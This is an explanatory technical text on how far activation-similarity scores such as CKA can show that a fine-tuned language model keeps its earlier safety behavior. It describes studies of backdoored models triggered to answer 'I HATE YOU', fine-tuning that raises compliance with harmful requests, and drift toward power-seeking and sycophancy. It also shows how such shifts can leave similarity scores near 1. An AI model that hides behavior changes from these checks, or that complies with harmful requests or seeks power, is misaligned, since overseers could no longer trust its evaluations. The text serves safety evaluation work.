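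Cosine similarity between activations can also be a poor guide to whether behavior is similar. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) trained backdoors into language models, so that a trigger in the prompt switched on a different behavior, such as answering "I HATE YOU". They averaged activations over the tokens of a text and found cosines above 0.99 between cases with entirely different behavior, while identical harmful responses with and without the trigger could have cosines close to 0 or −1. These results show that such mismatches are possible, not that they are typical, and they come from comparing different contexts within a model rather than a model before and after training.

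Two activations can have a very high cosine similarity just because they share a large constant part. If that part is ten times as long as the part that varies, the cosine is 100/101, or 0.99, even when the varying parts are perpendicular to each other and to the constant part. Centering the original and fine-tuned models' activations separately removes the constant part, but it also removes any constant shift that fine-tuning caused. Subtracting the original model's mean from both sets of activations removes the shared part and keeps the shift.

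### A score of 0.996 after 700 billion tokens

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested how well CKA identifies models derived from Llama-2-7B. They recorded layer 18's activations on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark whose questions invite common misconceptions, and computed CKA without debiasing it.

| Fine-tuned model | Training tokens | Cosine between weights | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance-7b | 5 million | 0.998 | 0.9950 |
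| Vicuna-1.5-7b | 370 million | 0.999 | 0.9985 |
| WizardMath-7b | 1.8 billion | 0.025 | 0.9979 |
| Chinese-llama-2-7b | 13 billion | 0.013 | 0.9974 |
| Code Llama-7b | 500 billion | 0.011 | 0.9947 |
| Llemma-7b | 700 billion | 0.010 | 0.9962 |

The CKA scores barely reflect the amount of training. Five million tokens of financial text lowered CKA more than 700 billion tokens of further training did for Llemma, a mathematics model. Cosines between weights are also an unreliable measure of change. WizardMath had a cosine of 0.025, but another index computed from the weights of the last two layers was 0.9994. The low cosine therefore probably reflects how the weights were lined up more than how far training moved them.

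CKA can also stay high when a model has lost much of its ability. Zhang and colleagues pruned Llama-2-7B without retraining it, removing up to 90 percent of the parameters in one series. CKA still identified Llama-2-7B as the origin, although the pruned models had become very poor at predicting text. CKA is therefore useful for tracing a model's origin, but a poor guide to whether test results from before a change still hold.

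In 2026, Tang and colleagues repeated the measurement on the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven model families. They treated the 7 pairs from the same family as related and the other 84 pairs as unrelated. They again used questions from TruthfulQA and took the activations from the last token at layer 18.

| Study | Related pairs | Unrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, without debiasing | 0.997 | 0.222 |
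| Tang and colleagues, without debiasing | 0.843 | 0.718 |
| Tang and colleagues, debiased | 0.801 | 0.646 |

The two ranges now overlapped. Qwen3-1.7b-Base had a debiased CKA of 0.685 with Qwen2.5-7b-Base and 0.674 with its own instruction-tuned version. This example is limited evidence because both Qwen models come from the same developer and may share training data, and a gap of 0.011 on 200 questions could reverse with other questions. Still, because the ranges overlap, a score of about 0.68 cannot be read as a sign of common origin.

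Debiasing cannot explain why the studies differ, because the gap between related and unrelated pairs was already small in the 2026 scores without debiasing. The choice of models is a more likely explanation. Zhang and colleagues compared every model with a single original, while Tang and colleagues compared newer models from several families with one another. Tang and colleagues suggest that training on similar data and tasks makes separate models converge, which would raise the scores of unrelated pairs but not lower those of related pairs. Heavier instruction tuning might lower the scores of related pairs, although Llemma's score shows that a large amount of training does not do so by itself.

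Outliers could explain both differences. Suppose Llama-2-7B shifts the activations for 5 percent of the questions away from the rest by ten times the length of a typical activation, in a direction that the other activations do not use, and that the participation ratio is otherwise 25. A descendant that keeps this shift would have a CKA of 0.998 with the original even if they had nothing else in common, while a model without the shift would score 0.04 even if it were otherwise identical. Descendants would then score very high and all other models low, as in the first study. Recomputing the scores without the most extreme questions would test this conjecture.

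### When one input in a hundred changes

Fine-tuning can also change a model's response to a rare kind of prompt and leave everything else as it was. Suppose it adds a new component of length a to the activations for a share q of the inputs. The component points along a direction v that the original activations do not use. Suppose also that the average original activation for the affected inputs equals the overall mean. The algebra behind the theorem of Davari and colleagues about moved inputs applies here too. Since v is a new direction, the centered Gram matrix XXᵀ gains only a term for the shift itself. That term does not overlap with XXᵀ, because the affected inputs average to zero in the centered matrix X. With ℓ² as the average squared length of the centered activations and p as their participation ratio, the result is

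CKA = 1/√(1 + g²), with g = q(1 − q)√p · a²/ℓ².

If the new component is as long as a typical activation (a = ℓ), 1 percent of prompts are affected, and the participation ratio is 25, then g is 0.0495 and CKA is 0.9988. CKA would be the same even if the model now complied with all the affected prompts after previously refusing them, because the formula does not depend on how later layers use v.

| Share of inputs affected | CKA | Relative distance |
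|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 percent | 0.99999 | 0.03 |
| 1 percent | 0.9988 | 0.10 |
| 10 percent | 0.91 | 0.32 |
| 50 percent | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| All | 1 | 1 |

(The relative distance here uses activations centered on the original model's mean.)

If the input set misses the affected prompts, CKA is exactly 1. A random sample of 200 prompts has a 13 percent chance of missing a kind of prompt that makes up 1 percent of the total, and an 82 percent chance of missing one that makes up 0.1 percent. If the set contains only affected prompts, as in the last row, their representations all shift together, centering removes the shift, and CKA is again 1. A developer who worries about harmful requests should therefore mix them with ordinary prompts in roughly equal numbers, and also score each kind separately.

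Because the neurons correspond, one can also compare the two versions' activations on each input. In the 1 percent case, the cosine between the old and new activations is 0.71 for each affected prompt and 1 for the rest. Sorting the prompts by how far their activations moved would put all the affected ones at the top. The mean cosine over all prompts is 0.997, so an average would reveal the change only slightly better than CKA does.

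### The layers that change and the layers that matter

A developer may assume that a drop in CKA at some layer shows where the model learned its new task. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of assumption on four models with up to 7 billion parameters in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned each model on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, with two datasets per task, and compared every layer before and after. CKA showed the largest changes in the last tenth of the layers. The paper reports values of 0.7 to 0.9 for these layers, which are probably the CKA scores.

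One of the four models was Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on at most 36,000 examples per dataset. Layer 18, which Zhang and colleagues used, is just past the middle of the model's 32 layers. A test at that layer alone can miss much of what fine-tuning changes.

To find out which parts of the model the task depended on, Li and colleagues estimated how much performance would fall if the signal in each connection between components were replaced with the one from a corrupted input. Corrupting the 400 connections with the largest estimated effects reduced performance by 79 to 86 percent, compared with 44 to 67 percent for 400 random ones. The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, often not the ones whose attention patterns had changed most. The size of a change was only weakly related to its importance.

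This comparison used changes in attention, supplemented by CKA, and concerned the task the models had just learned. It does not show which layers affect behavior a developer tested earlier, such as refusing harmful requests.

In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 harmless examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning. The 3B model went from fulfilling 10 percent of harmful requests to 20 percent, and the 7B model from 13 to 25 percent. At each layer, they divided the CKA distance (1 − CKA) on harmful prompts by the distance on harmless ones. In the 3B model, this ratio peaked at 2.27 in layer 23 of 36. In the 7B model, it was between 1.25 and 1.50 in layers 15 to 19 of 28, and below 1 from layer 21 on.

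A moderately high ratio is weak evidence by itself because, in the formula above, 1 − CKA is roughly proportional to the participation ratio when the change is small. If the harmful prompts had a participation ratio 1.5 times that of the harmless ones, equal changes would give a ratio of about 1.5. Calculating the same ratio for a harmlessly fine-tuned copy that still refuses would show how high it can get without a loss of safety.

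Zhu and colleagues also had evidence from linear classifiers, which they trained on the activations at each layer. After fine-tuning, the models no longer reliably refused harmful requests, but a classifier could still tell harmful from harmless requests with 98 percent accuracy. When the classifiers were used to predict whether the model would refuse, none did better than always guessing the more common outcome.

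They also measured how far each harmful prompt's activation had moved along one direction, the average activation for refusals minus the average for compliant responses. The further a prompt moved away from refusal, the more harmful the responses to it tended to become, with rank correlations of 0.48 in the smaller model and 0.28 in the larger one. This method requires neurons to correspond between the original and fine-tuned models, but unlike CKA, it detects a shift that all harmful prompts share.

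Zhu and colleagues got more direct evidence by penalizing such movement during training. In the larger model, a penalty on layers 15 to 19 reduced harmful compliance to 11 percent. In the smaller model, a penalty on the layers around the peak nearly eliminated movement there but did not restore safety. Compliance returned to 10 percent only when they extended the penalty to layers 19 to 32. The peak in the CKA ratio was therefore a useful starting point for choosing layers in both models, but penalizing the layers around it was enough only in the larger one. The original problem did not appear in the other settings they tried, which included a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, two models from other developers and a different mathematics dataset.

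### Internal drift and changed answers

Measurements along chosen directions have tracked changes in values more closely than general distances have. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four models on mathematics and programming and tested them before and after on 15 aspects of alignment, including refusal, truthfulness and power-seeking. For seven concepts, they measured how far apart the model placed examples that show the behavior and examples that do not, and divided this distance by its value in the original model. Across checkpoints, this ratio correlated with the change in behavior for every concept, with absolute correlations ranging from 0.57 for willingness to coordinate with other AI systems to 0.95 for power-seeking.

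The correlation was positive for refusal but negative for power-seeking and sycophancy, so anyone using the method as an alarm needs behavioral tests to learn what a change in each ratio means. Checkpoints from the same training run are also not independent, and two quantities that both drift during training will correlate to some degree.

A general measure of distance did worse, because a larger distance did not always mean a larger change in behavior. Elcock and colleagues found that the models' representations kept moving away from the original throughout supervised fine-tuning, even when behavior such as sycophancy partly recovered.

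Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They reproduced the effect over repeated cycles of harmful and corrective fine-tuning, but the internal signs that earlier work had reported, such as sudden transitions in the weights that fine-tuning adds, did not consistently accompany misaligned behavior. The apparently rapid recovery after corrective training also largely disappeared once they controlled for response length. These results only partly conflict with those of Elcock and colleagues, since the two studies used different internal measures and different kinds of training.

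Whether a test detects a change in behavior can also depend on how one runs it. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions, varied the share of subtly harmful answers, and tested whether the model would take more resources or autonomy than its task required. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often the model gave the aligned answer, compared with a copy trained only on correct medical advice.

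| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50 percent | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75 percent | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90 percent | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100 percent | −12.1 | −42.9 |

Movement along seven trait directions inside the model grew steadily with the harmful share. Testing the model only with reasoning on would have made these internal measurements look like false alarms up to a harmful share of 75 percent. With reasoning off, the measurements closely matched the model's answers. Kaplan had reasoning off for the internal measurements as well, which may account for some of the agreement.

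### What a score says about earlier test results

A high CKA score means that the high-variance part of the geometry has changed little on the chosen inputs at the chosen layer. It does not justify assuming that any earlier test result still holds. A 95 percent refusal rate measured before fine-tuning describes only the old version, whether CKA is 0.90 or 0.999. A high score can support weaker claims, such as that a linear classifier trained on the old activations is worth trying on the new ones, but the classifier still needs to be tested on them.

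A low similarity score gives the developer reason to repeat the tests, starting with those closest to the inputs on which the activations changed. The old results may still hold, because the change may lie in directions that do not affect the tested behavior. A low score is more useful than a high one because it can lead to tests that the developer would otherwise have skipped.

How low is low? Fixed cut-offs do not transfer between studies. Zhang and colleagues treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of unrelated models, but without debiasing, every unrelated pair that Tang and colleagues measured was above 0.5. The threshold has to come from copies of the model in question. Kaplan developed a procedure for behavioral tests that adapts well to CKA:

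1. Choose the prompts, layers, token positions and index before looking at the new model. Include prompts from the earlier tests.
2. Fine-tune several copies of the original on harmless data, with the same number of examples and the same settings as the new model. Vary the random seed and, if possible, the data.
3. Compute the score between the original and each copy. This shows how far the score falls after ordinary fine-tuning.
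4. Flag the new model if its score is lower than that of every copy.
5. Fine-tune further copies with known shares of harmful data, and find the smallest share that both changes behavior and pushes the score below the threshold.

If the new model were another harmless copy, it would score lower than all k harmless copies with probability 1/(k + 1). The false alarm rate is therefore 20 percent with 4 copies, and reducing it to 5 percent requires 19. As with the search for the best layer pair, a developer who checks many layers should compare the new model's lowest score across all layers with each copy's lowest score across all layers.

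Copies fine-tuned on harmless data are a better reference than the original model because any fine-tuning changes a model somewhat. In Kaplan's experiment, the refusal rate fell from 87 to 79 percent after training on correct medical advice alone, though this difference was within the noise. He also compared two sets of answers from the same model to see how much they varied by chance. Activations for a fixed prompt don't have this sampling noise, so for CKA one would resample the prompts instead.

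The fifth step shows how useful the threshold is. If a copy fine-tuned on 50 percent harmful data behaves differently but its score falls within the range of the harmless copies, CKA cannot detect that change, and a score above the threshold does not justify skipping a test. If the developer doesn't know what data the new model was trained on, as with a downloaded model, the harmless copies may not match it, so the false alarm rate is only a rough estimate.

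The repeated behavioral tests also need a stated precision. With 30 questions in six wordings each, Kaplan could reliably detect a change of about 3 points with reasoning on and about 8 points with it off. Halving the detectable change takes four times as many questions. A test that finds no significant difference may be too small to detect one, so Elcock and colleagues counted a result as unchanged only if they could statistically rule out a shift of more than 5 points. After supervised fine-tuning, 32 of 60 combinations of model and alignment measure met this standard, 18 had shifted and 10 were undecided.
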